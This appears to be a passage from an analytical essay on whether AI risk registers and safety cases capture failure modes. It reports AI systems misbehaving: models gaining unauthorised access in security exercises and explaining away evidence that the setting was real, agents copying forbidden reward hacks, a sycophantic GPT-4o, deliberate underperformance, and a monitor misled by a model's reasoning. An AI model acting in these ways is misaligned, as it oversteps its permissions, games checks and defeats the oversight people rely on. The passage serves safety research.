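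Bloomfield and Rushby think that people can often anticipate the hazards of AI. They discuss Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016, within a day of its release. Users had prompted it to post abusive messages, which people familiar with the internet could have predicted.

### Five surprises

The following cases from 2025 and 2026 include two laboratory experiments. The classification of each case depends on what people had published before the failure came to light. A failure is unlisted if the developer had not described it, underrated if the developer had described it but not adequately tested for it or guarded against it, and guarded against if existing safeguards worked.

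In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. The company suggests that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

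OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time. But the release process had no test for it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and the company released it anyway because other tests and a small trial with users looked good. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* contrasts this with OpenAI's public promise of "rigorous measurement". The risk was underrated because OpenAI had listed sycophancy as a failure but not as one that could stop a release.

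The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Bloomfield and Rushby had criticised a similar emphasis in international safety commitments four months earlier, arguing that imperfect AI could do great damage to society without any malicious user.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents, across seven test runs, in which four Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment had left them connected.

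The two faults Anthropic identified in the models' behaviour were biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that its surroundings were real, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. The company had described milder forms of both in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, from April, describes rare cases in which the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task. In the June card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. At least one of the test runs, from January, took place before either card appeared, but both cards were public by the time the company disclosed the first incidents at the end of July.

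Anthropic concludes that the incidents were not "categorically new failure modes", but admits that it did not anticipate them in testing and that they changed its view of how severe the consequences of these known faults could be. This suggests the failure modes were underrated. The company had never run a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no permitted solution. When it later built one, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. At 80%, a handful of runs would have exposed the problem, but the testers had not created the conditions for it.

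*Reward hacking* means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied whether it spreads among AI agents, which are models that work with little human direction. In 17 experiments, 20,111 agents each received a programming problem with one faulty test. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. It could also cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

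When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Models varied, however, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

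Researchers had listed reward hacking as a failure mode for a decade, but they had added its spread between agents much more recently. Other researchers had also reported this spread in 2026. In September, two months before Vaid's paper, Anthropic had said it was adapting its tests to include several agents working together. The failure was therefore underrated if the entry is "reward hacking", but new in 2026 if the entry is "agents copy each other's cheating". Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems, so the results do not show how often such cheating starts or spreads in ordinary work.

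**From insecure code to malicious advice.** The best candidate for an unlisted failure mode is *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues' summary, models given extra training to write insecure code went on to give malicious advice on entirely different topics. No developer appears to have warned of this beforehand. Vaid cites 2024 research in which models that learned to cheat on some tasks went on to cheat on unrelated ones, so people knew that bad behaviour could spread. But writing insecure code and giving harmful advice are less alike than two kinds of cheating. Researchers found emergent misalignment in the laboratory, before anyone had linked it to a serious accident.

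In November 2025, Anthropic said it had thwarted the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly by AI (Smith, *Fortune*, 2025). A year earlier, Goemans and colleagues had called threats from AI acting autonomously speculative but suggested that future safety cases might need to consider them. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which follows reports on misuse that Anthropic had published since March 2025, covers further operations in seven areas of harm that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These failures were listed and guarded against, but Anthropic could disrupt only the operations it noticed, and some had presumably done harm by then.

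### Old classes and rare behaviour

People who think lists can work will point out that most of these failures were familiar. Vaid cites a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues for reward hacking and a 2023 paper by Sharma, Tong and colleagues for models' tendency to agree with their users. A team that had read these papers could have put both problems in a register years before the events of 2025 and 2026. In the two cases above where a model's own behaviour affected the public or outside organisations, the risk was underrated, much as it was with the Shuttle's seals and foam.

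Better measurement can reduce underrating. A behaviour may be too rare to appear in a test but still occur every day among millions of users. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose a way to forecast some of these behaviours from smaller samples. They estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a particular behaviour, then focus on the prompts most likely to produce it. The highest likelihood in the sample grows predictably as they add prompts, so they can extrapolate to the much larger number of prompts that a model will receive in use.

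Suppose the hospital wants to know how often its model will invent an allergy. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so engineers can calculate the chance of a particular false sentence without waiting for it to appear. In this invented example, they find the following:

| Notes tested | Chance of an invented allergy for the worst note |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
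| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Each time the number of notes grows tenfold, the worst note's chance of producing an invented allergy also grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, the worst of a million notes will have about a 1 in 100 chance, which the hospital can estimate without collecting that many.

Anthropic's investigation gives a real example of rare behaviour that people could have counted earlier. In about 0.025% of Claude Mythos 5's training episodes, or 1 in 4,000, the model behaved recklessly, dishonestly or destructively and justified this by saying that its surroundings were simulated. This was true in training, but the excuse resembles the one in the later incidents. Someone who read 1,000 random episodes would have had a 78% chance of seeing no examples. By the 3/*n* rule, they would have needed to read about 12,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least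 one.

The behaviour was concentrated in certain tasks that involved websites or computer programs. Early in training, its rate in these tasks was about 0.65%, so 460 episodes would have been enough. But somebody would have needed a reason to look there, and Anthropic says it had not been tracking biased reasoning closely before it analysed the incidents.

Forecasts of this type only cover behaviours that somebody has already named, so they can correct an entry's rating but cannot add a missing entry. The test must also resemble later use, as with the hospital's trial. A developer who tested Vaid's agents one at a time might have predicted a cheating rate of about 7%. Testing many more agents individually would have made that prediction more precise without revealing that the rate could rise to 94% in a team.

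### How broadly to describe a failure mode

Four of the five cases can change category depending on how someone describes the failure.

| Case | Narrow description | Broad description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Several training changes, each apparently beneficial, combine to make a model flatter users | A model tells users what they want to hear |
| Security tests | A model attacks real targets in an exercise that looks partly simulated and has no permitted solution | A model is reckless in pursuit of a task |
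| Spread of cheating | An agent copies a teammate's forbidden solution from a shared record | A model exploits a flaw in how its work is graded |
| Emergent misalignment | Extra training on insecure code leads to malicious advice | A bad habit learned on one task appears in others |

The broad descriptions were all in print before the failures came to light or researchers began to study them, but nobody seems to have listed the narrow ones. Somebody could therefore choose the left-hand descriptions to argue that unknown failures dominate, or the right-hand ones to defend lists. Every incident is new if its description includes the date and the name of the organisation, while a register entry as broad as "the model does something harmful" covers them all.

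A practical way to choose between them is to ask whether the description would have led a competent tester to run a test that revealed the failure. "A model tells users what they want to hear" probably would have, because a tester could present the same mistaken opinion to the old and new versions of GPT-4o and count how often each agreed. OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process soon after withdrawing the update, which suggests the broad description was specific enough to use.

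The entry "A model is reckless in pursuit of a task" is harder to judge. Anthropic had this description and many skilled testers, but did not think of an impossible exercise in a setting that looked half real. The entry might have passed if it had added that recklessness is most likely when a task has no honest solution. The entry "A bad habit learned on one task appears in others" probably fails, because it would not lead a tester to train a model on insecure code and then ask it for advice about something else.

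The same criterion helps the hospital. The entry "The summary misleads the doctor" is too broad to suggest a particular test. A narrower entry would be "The summary gives too little weight to an observation because of who recorded it." The hospital could easily test for this by changing only the job title of the person who wrote each observation in a set of notes and comparing the summaries. It could write the narrower entry without knowing that nurses were the group affected.

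A description can also change during an investigation. Anthropic's first account of the security incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated them as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly described their surroundings as a simulation. Six weeks later, the company decided that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed, and classified their behaviour as misaligned. A register would list a badly configured test environment and a model that explains away evidence as separate entries, with different owners and remedies.

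Developers also have an interest in the answer, because a company looks less careless if it calls a failure unforeseeable, and its product looks better understood if it calls the failure a known type. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent research organisation, investigate the four incidents with access to transcripts and staff. An outside investigator is better placed to judge what the company could have foreseen.

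### Why a count of surprises is not a share of risk

Even if everyone agreed on how to sort the incidents, a category's share of incidents could be very different from its share of the harm. Suppose a developer records 20 surprises in a year. Sixteen are unlisted and injure 10 people each, and four are underrated and injure 1,000 people each. Unlisted failures make up 80% of the surprises but cause only 160 of the 4,160 injuries, or about 4%. If one of the 16 had instead injured 100,000 people, unlisted failures would have caused about 96% of the injuries while still making up 80% of the surprises.

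Exposure varies as much as severity. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week when OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The security incidents involved seven test runs. A small increase in bad advice across hundreds of millions of conversations might do more total harm than all seven runs, or less, because each run was far more serious than a flattering reply. Nobody has published an estimate of either harm that would allow a comparison. Vaid's agents cheated thousands of times without injuring anyone, so including those experiments would greatly increase a count of failures without changing a count of injuries.

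Safeguards distort the count too. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 three leading developers added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon. If those safeguards work, the count will never include such an attack. But even a small remaining chance of one could outweigh every incident on record. Developers have listed this risk for years, so leaving it out of the count makes unknown failures seem more important than they are.

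Other biases work in the opposite direction. People notice failures more easily when they have a name and a test for them, so listed failures are more likely to be recorded. Researchers, meanwhile, have more reason to publish a surprising failure than another example of a familiar one, and companies choose which incidents to disclose.

Records of past incidents may also omit the failures that will matter most in future. The Shuttle flew 24 times without a death before the Challenger disaster. If the worst failure of a future model is a rare catastrophe, its share of the total risk will appear close to zero in the records until it happens.

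Five selected cases therefore cannot show which type of failure dominates. They are evidence against the claim that the most visible failures were entirely unforeseen, since the developers had already described the general type of failure in all three cases that reached beyond a laboratory. They also suggest that a type of failure can be described without being understood. The argument that unknown failure modes dominate depends mainly on harm that nobody has observed or attributed to AI, which is difficult to rule out or measure.

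### What data would settle the matter

A developer could begin by publishing a dated list of failure modes before each release, with the expected frequency and severity of each. After release, investigators would record all the harmful failures they could find, estimate how many people each one affected and how badly, and decide whether it was on the list. The share of harm from unknown failure modes would then be

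harm from unlisted failures ÷ harm from all failures.

Comparing the listed failures with their original ratings would show how much additional harm came from underrating them. People who did not write the list should sort the failures, and they should agree in advance on a rule for breadth. One way to apply the tester's criterion is to give the old list to experts who have not heard of the incident, ask them to design tests from it, and check whether any of those tests would have exposed the failure.

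Records from one release would not be enough, because if a single accident caused 90% of the harm, the result would depend almost entirely on how investigators classified that accident. Investigators would need records from many releases and several developers, and even these would teach them more about frequent harms than about rare catastrophes. The Good–Turing estimate could be calculated from the same records, but it doesn't account for severity.

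The search for failures also must not depend on the list. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. The search was thorough for one type of event, but it was not designed to find a failure that left no sign of internet access.

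A random sample would be fairer, but it would have to be very large. If 1 conversation in 100,000 contained a serious failure, investigators would need about 10 million conversations to find 100 failures. People could not read that many, so they would have to use AI models for the first pass, and these can share the blind spots of the models they review. In the incident that concerned Anthropic most, one of its monitors flagged only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the setting as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50%.

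## Does an incomplete list make people overconfident?

Critics of registers say that a tidy list gives readers false confidence. Psychologists have tested a similar claim with diagrams of what can go wrong with a car.

### The car that would not start

A *fault tree* is a diagram that begins with a failure and branches into its possible causes. In 1978, the psychologists Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reported an experiment in which they showed college students a fault tree for a car that fails to start. Their *Facts vs. Fears* (1980) describes the experiment and gives the figures. The full tree had six main branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine, and mischief. A seventh category covered "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each.

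Two more groups saw pruned trees, each missing three branches. Anyone who noticed the omissions should have moved the missing share to "all other problems". Students with the full tree attributed 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to "all other problems", a total of 46.8%. Students whose tree lacked the starting system, ignition and mischief branches should therefore have attributed about 46.8% to "all other problems", but they attributed 14.0%.

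| Who saw the pruned tree | Missing branches | Share "other" should have received | Share it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition system, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition system, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The third column comes from the estimates of people who saw the full tree (93 students and 13 mechanics), so the experiment shows how much the answers depended on the diagram, not how often batteries fail. Most of the missing branches' share went to the branches that were still visible. In the first group of students, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2% and the fuel system's from 19.3% to 30.9%.

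The instructions told everyone that the main categories "probably don't cover all possibilities" and that this was why the tree had a category for other problems. So these people had the equivalent of entry D4, with an explanation, and still gave it less than half the weight it should have had.

A second study repeated the result. It also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought the car was less likely to fail to start, for any reason, than people who saw the full tree did. This finding is closer to the criticism that incomplete registers make people overconfident.

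Slovic and colleagues also found that people attributed about 30% more failures to the same set of problems when it appeared as two branches instead of one. Extra detail under a branch made little difference, because people could judge a branch about as well from its name alone. The hospital's register puts every unknown failure mode in a single row but gives three fairly ordinary gaps a row each.

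### Mechanics, managers and other experts

The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as ordinary people, but the figures can be read more favorably. With the full tree, students assigned 39.0 percentage points to the three branches missing from the shortened tree, and mechanics assigned 38.1. When those branches were missing, "other" rose by 6.2 points among students and 15.5 among mechanics. Students had therefore moved about 16% of the missing share to "other", where it belonged, and mechanics about 41%. Some of that difference may be due to chance, because there were so few mechanics.

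Later research supports the more favorable interpretation. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) reports four experiments on the same bias. In the first, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but even they did not fully adjust for what was missing.

In 1988, Dubé-Rioux and Russo replicated the effect with managers and partly reduced it by having people think of more causes before they answered. The hospital could try this by asking its doctors for further ways a summary might mislead before they rate D4. But the number it asks for may matter. In the second of the four experiments from 2000, people who came up with fewer causes gave "all other problems" a larger share than people who came up with more. The longer task felt harder, and people apparently took this to mean that there was not much left to find. The last two experiments suggest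 that this happens mainly to people who know less about the subject, who judge by how easily causes come to mind, while people who know more judge by the causes they recall.

If the hospital asked for 20 further failure modes, a doctor who struggled to think of more than five might conclude that the list was nearly complete. Clinical experience would help the doctor judge what a misleading summary could do to a patient, but it would help less with understanding how the model produces one. Few people may know enough about that to avoid drawing the same conclusion.

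### Why the catch-all category gets too little

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations. They varied the credibility of the story behind the fault tree, and separately watched people generate causes, to isolate the effect of memory. The explanations are compatible, and each would affect the hospital differently.

- **Availability.** People judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. "Battery" brings a dead battery to mind, whereas "all other problems" brings nothing in particular. If this explains the bias, prompts should help, at least for failures that somebody could recall.
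- **Ambiguity.** People may be unsure where a listed category ends, and so put a missing cause under one of the visible headings. A reader of the hospital's list might assume that "omits a fact" already covers a summary that plays down a nurse's observation. Sharper definitions would help here.
- **Credibility.** People may assume that whoever drew the tree put in the important causes. They would then be answering sensibly, given what they believed about its author.

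The third explanation makes the bias seem more reasonable. Most lists include the main items, and the students had no reason to suspect that someone had deleted the battery. Readers of an insulin pump's hazard list can reasonably assume that it includes the main hazards, but D4 is a reason to doubt this of the hospital's list.

### From causes to doubts

A fault tree lists causes of failure, while a register lists doubts about an argument. The hospital has both kinds of list, and the experiments apply most directly to its list of causes, which covers the ways a summary can mislead a doctor. A board that read only that list would probably give too little weight to anything missing from it.

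The figures do not transfer to the register itself. The students' estimates had to add up to 100, so whatever they failed to give to "other" had to go elsewhere. Register ratings have no fixed total, so a board member can rate D1 "high" without lowering D4's rating, and there is no reason to expect the same shortfall.

Each entry in a register is also a reason for distrust, so a longer register should make readers more cautious. The second car study supports this, since the fuller tree made failure seem more likely. This gives organizations an incentive to record fewer doubts. If two hospitals bought the same model and one carelessly recorded three doubts while the other recorded thirty, a board that saw only the shorter register might trust the model more than a board that saw only the longer one.

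Another difference is that every student in the experiment had presumably heard of a dead battery and could have thought of it if prompted. People can't recall a failure mode that nobody has described, so the bias might be worse for D4. But readers who know that a system is strange may be warier than people thinking about cars.

The most important difference is that the experimenters compared a short list with a long one, while critics of registers need a comparison between a register and no register. People can be overconfident without any list, so taking D1 to D4 away from the hospital's board would not make its members humble. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before the clay under it gave way. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and none of the ranges contained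 it. When people are asked for ranges that are 98% certain, they miss the true value between 20% and 50% of the time, instead of 2%.

### How readers react to a disclosed risk

Critics also worry that admitting a weakness makes people treat it more leniently. Slovic and colleagues collected mixed evidence on how people respond to disclosures of risk.

In one experiment, people read one of two leaflets about an unnamed drug, which was an oral contraceptive. The manufacturer had written one leaflet for patients and the other for doctors. Readers of the patients' leaflet thought that users were 5.1 times as likely as non-users to die of blood clots, while readers of the doctors' leaflet thought they were 2.5 times as likely. But the first group's estimate of the overall death rate was much lower, at 1 in 40,000 compared with 1 in 2,000. Slovic and colleagues think this was because the patients'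 leaflet gave some actual rates of death and illness, which were far lower than readers of the doctors' leaflet imagined.

A register could have the same split effect, depending on its wording. The same gap could be described as "summaries of other hospitals' notes may contain three times as many errors", which sounds alarming, or as "two extra errors per 100,000 summaries", which sounds minor. An expert who tested only one wording would not learn whether disclosure generally reassures people.

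Seeing a number also influences people's later estimates. Researchers asked two groups to estimate yearly deaths in the United States from 40 causes. They told one group that about 50,000 people die in motor vehicle accidents and the other that about 1,000 die by electrocution. Both facts were accurate, but the second group gave lower estimates for most causes, in some cases by a factor of five. If the hospital's board read that D1 might add 2 serious harms per 100,000 summaries and then had to guess a figure for D4, it would probably start near 2, even though the pessimist's estimate was 40.

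Disclosure can also frighten people. In the 1970s, scientists working on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, drew public attention to a remote risk of contamination. They were praised at first, but speculation grew, and critics later vilified the scientists whose restraint had started the discussion. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer explaining, one by one, why each way radioactive waste might escape from a salt bed is unlikely. The audience might leave thinking mainly about how many ways there are. These are only an anecdote and a thought experiment, but they fit the car studies, in which a fuller list of causes made failure seem more likely.

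Fear of such a reaction would give authors a reason to leave doubts out or word them mildly. Writing a doubt down may also make people feel free to take more risk. Flood defences are a loose parallel. Dams and levees make floods rarer, but according to Slovic and colleagues they also encourage people to build on the flood plain. Each flood then does so much more damage that the average yearly loss is larger than it was before the dams. Similarly, a hospital board that had received a register might extend the model to intensive care because it believed the gaps were now under management, even though an entry marked "accept for now", unlike a levee, provides no protection.

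### Assurance that nobody has earned

Organisations can be overconfident for reasons that experiments on individual readers would not reveal. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for safety work that gives people assurance it does not justify. They find it in both past accidents and everyday safety work.

Suppose the hospital closes D3 after a second team regrades a sample, but that team has the same training and checklist as the first. Teams with the same blind spots will tend to agree even if the first team graded badly. The hospital would have a report, a signature and a closed entry, but no better reason than before to trust the graders, even if everyone worked hard and honestly. To judge whether the regrading justifies closing D3, someone has to ask what result would have led the hospital to keep it open,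 and whether the regrading could have produced that result.

### The Nimrod hazard record

In September 2006, an RAF reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot duct. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) is the report of the inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, and Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints its executive summary.

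Between 2001 and 2005, BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the aircraft's safety case and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and some hazards were in both groups. One of these was Hazard H73, a catastrophic fire caused by the hot duct.

So the record contained the fatal hazard about two years before the accident, with a label showing that nobody had finished assessing it. The summary gives several reasons why this did not stop anyone:

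- At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open.
- The project team did not read the company's reports carefully.
- QinetiQ approved the work without having read any of the reports.
- When the project team later dealt with the outstanding hazards, it rated H73 "Tolerable".

The judge, Haddon-Cave, adds in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had played no part in the safety case, and very few knew it existed. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepts full responsibility for failings in how it applied its own procedures,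 and apologises for them.

An "Open" hazard is close to an assurance deficit, since both mark something nobody has found out yet. The Nimrod example therefore counts heavily against the idea that recording a gap is enough to make people act on it. It is weaker evidence that the record caused the overconfidence. According to the summary, the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They believed this before the safety case was finished, and the record did not change their minds. The belief also helps to explain why they treated the work as a form-filling exercise.

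Yet the summary also states that the handover lulled the project team and QinetiQ into a false sense of security. The claim that someone had completed a safety case reassured them, but they would have learned otherwise if they had read the entries. When the project team finally rated H73, it rated the hazard too low, much as engineers had underrated the Shuttle's seals and foam. A closed entry marked "Tolerable" probably reassured people more than an open one.

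Haddon-Cave wrote with knowledge of the crash, and a hazard that looks obvious afterwards may have been one of many similar entries in 2004. Aircraft that land safely don't prompt public inquiries into their safety cases, and some of those cases may also have had 40% of their hazards open. If so, the figure would be a poor predictor of accidents. But the summary does not rest on the percentage alone. It concludes that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

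### Paper safety

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally, and described the result as "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. Many safety cases were long and hard to understand, and some gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote the safety cases in back offices, auditors checked the process but not the substance, and the finished documents sat on shelves. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes the review's finding of "a yawning gap between the appearance and reality of safety".

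In the speech, Haddon-Cave recalls that Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar criticism of railway safety cases. One witness, a former railway inspector, complained that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" when they should have been checking what happened in practice.

Tim Kelly of the University of York, one of the researchers behind the 2011 scheme for confidence arguments, had already described seven traps for people who write safety cases, which Haddon-Cave also lists. One of the two that apply directly to registers is claiming that "All identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and citing the hazard log, when the log shows a less straightforward position. The hospital would fall into this trap if its argument tree said "all assurance deficits are acceptable" and cited the register. The register's existence alone would reassure a reader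 who did not open it, and a longer register might make the claim look better supported.

The other trap is the illusion of pictures, in which complex, colourful diagrams can make authors and readers confident regardless of the quality of the argument. Columns of coloured ratings could do the same.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, and in the speech calls them invaluable when people use them properly. The review recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", so that nobody would start by assuming safety, and backing each one with a single risk register. It also recommended giving front-line crews and maintenance staff a major role in writing them. MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, a British military manual on safety cases for air systems, now has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on both the Nimrod traps and Kelly's. Warnings in a manual can also become paperwork if people merely tick a box to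 confirm that they have read them.

### Testing registers on their readers

Accident inquiries explain how paperwork failed in particular cases, but they cannot show how often it fails or whether people would have done better without it. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins find little serious research into whether safety cases make systems safer than other uses of the same money and effort. They consider confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, a credible objection. They add that the evidence for most other safety activities is no better, because the effects are hard to measure. They argue that safety cases almost certainly have some effect, if only by taking money from other work, so researchers should compare rival theories of what that effect is.

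One theory is that a register's entries show readers where to look, and another is that they give readers an excuse to stop looking. Both could be true of different readers, or of the same reader at different times.

To compare the theories for AI systems, researchers could write a safety case for a model such as the hospital's, plant a serious flaw that no entry mentions, and give the case to professional safety case reviewers. Some reviewers would receive no register, some would receive D1 to D3, and some would receive all four entries, including the catch-all. The researchers would record how many reviewers found the flaw, how many approved the model, and how sure they were. If the second theory is right, reviewers with D1 to D3 should find the flaw less often than reviewers with no register, and feel surer of their decision. Comparing reviewers who had D1 to D3 with those who had all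 four entries would show whether the catch-all helps.

The experiment would also need a version of the case without the flaw. Otherwise, a register that made reviewers reject every model would appear to work very well.

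## What does an incomplete register still achieve?

Defenders of registers say that even a list known to be incomplete keeps the people who write it honest about the gaps they know of and shows researchers where to look next. Neither claim requires measuring the remaining risk, so both could hold even if nobody can say how much harm lies behind D4.

### What people can do with a written gap

Suppose the hospital enters D1 in its register with a date and the name of the engineer responsible. A board member can then ask why the engineer thought notes from two hospitals were enough for a first test. An auditor can check a year later whether anyone collected notes from other hospitals, as planned in the decision column. If the model does badly at a third hospital, the engineer cannot claim that nobody could have foreseen it. A nurse who reads the list of failure modes can also point out that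 it contains nothing about nurses' observations, which would not be possible if the hospital had only announced that the model was safe.

A register makes evasion riskier later, but only if somebody outside the team reads the entries. It does not make anyone honest when they write them. The record for the Nimrod aircraft listed the fatal hazard as "Open", but the people who should have acted on it did not read the reports properly. The claim that a register encourages honesty therefore needs testing on one that competent outsiders have read closely.

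### The outside review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind argues that a model with aims of its own would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. It concludes that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because the model did badly on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. DeepMind also published several doubts about its own argument, which is unusual among AI developers.

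Six people reviewed this case for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which appeared in April 2026. Each worked on it about one day a week for three months, for a total of roughly four person-months. Together they had expertise in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim at the start and could comment on a draft near the end.

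Two of the reviewers went through the argument claim by claim and listed 20 doubts. They marked ten of these as doubts that DeepMind had already noted, although one of the ten repeats another. Sorted by subject, the doubts look like this:

| Subject of the doubt | Already noted by DeepMind | Added by the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the top claim | 0 | 1 |
| Which abilities severe harm requires, and how much of them | 3 | 5 |
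| Whether people would oversee a model as well as they oversee employees | 2 | 1 |
| The tests of the model's abilities | 5 | 3 |
| **Total** | **10** | **10** |

DeepMind had conceded, for example, that its tests might be too hard or too specific to predict how the model would behave elsewhere, and that it had compared the model with very few people, whose results varied a lot. The reviewers added that the top claim covered any severe harm from a misaligned model, while the argument dealt only with scheming. They also found that the cited sources did not show an expert consensus on how much situational awareness severe harm requires. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests checked essentially the same ability, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three separate tests.

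DeepMind did question part of its own theory, noting that a model might not need the stealth of the most skilled humans because it might act faster than its overseers, have more opportunities to cause harm, or have coding skills beyond human comprehension. But none of the ten doubts marked as DeepMind's concerned the scope of the top claim or whether severe harm requires situational awareness. Authors may find it hardest to question the claim they set out to defend. One safety case cannot establish that, but it is a reason to have someone else review the top of the argument tree.

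The reviewers also used DeepMind's own doubts to criticize its case. The company had conceded that a model might score badly for reasons other than inability, including deliberate underperformance. The reviewers called this a doubt that DeepMind had raised and then ignored, because the rest of the case treats the scores as reliable. The case also assumes that people will oversee the model at least as closely as they oversee employees. DeepMind had given reasons to doubt this, such as economic pressure to deploy models with weaker oversight, and the reviewers based one of their three main objections partly on those reasons.

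DeepMind's diagram includes the claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and lists the supporting evidence as "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers looked for both but found only a short paragraph of reasoning by analogy. If DeepMind had left the claim implicit, as authors often do, the reviewers would have had no label to check.

The reviewers' evidence against this claim is uneven. They cite two accidents as especially clear cases of severe harm under ordinary oversight. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and one estimate put the losses in Britain alone at $2 billion or more. In August 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers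 adopted their own definition, which sets the financial threshold at $1 billion. Only CrowdStrike passes that threshold, but one good counter-example is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen.

### Doubts without a verdict

The reviewers' main complaint about the doubts DeepMind had listed is that the company neither quantified the risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

The demand for numbers is hard to defend because numerical methods have done poorly on safety arguments. The reviewers declined to publish numerical scores for the strength of DeepMind's evidence because the necessary estimates were "highly subjective", and used five verbal categories instead. They rated the tests as moderate support for the claim that the model did badly at DeepMind's tasks, and weak support for the claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in use.

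The other half of the complaint is much stronger, because DeepMind could have explained each doubt without putting a number on it. It could have written what it would expect to see if the doubt were justified and why it was willing to go ahead in the meantime. Without that, a reader can tell that DeepMind is aware of a problem, but not whether it has thought the problem through.

The review is good evidence that outsiders can use a list of doubts, but weak evidence that the list made anyone safer. The reviewers could not establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. DeepMind had limited the case to the model's immediate successors over about four months, and the review appeared well after that. It is also unclear how much the reviewers needed the list. The doubts they wrote down after a first reading, at least when pooled, already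 included many of the problems they later worked out in detail.

Candour also exposes a developer to criticism, since critics can quote every doubt it publishes, and a company can avoid review altogether by publishing nothing. The reviewers could examine this case only because DeepMind had published it, and they acknowledge that criticism like theirs might discourage developers from publishing the next one.

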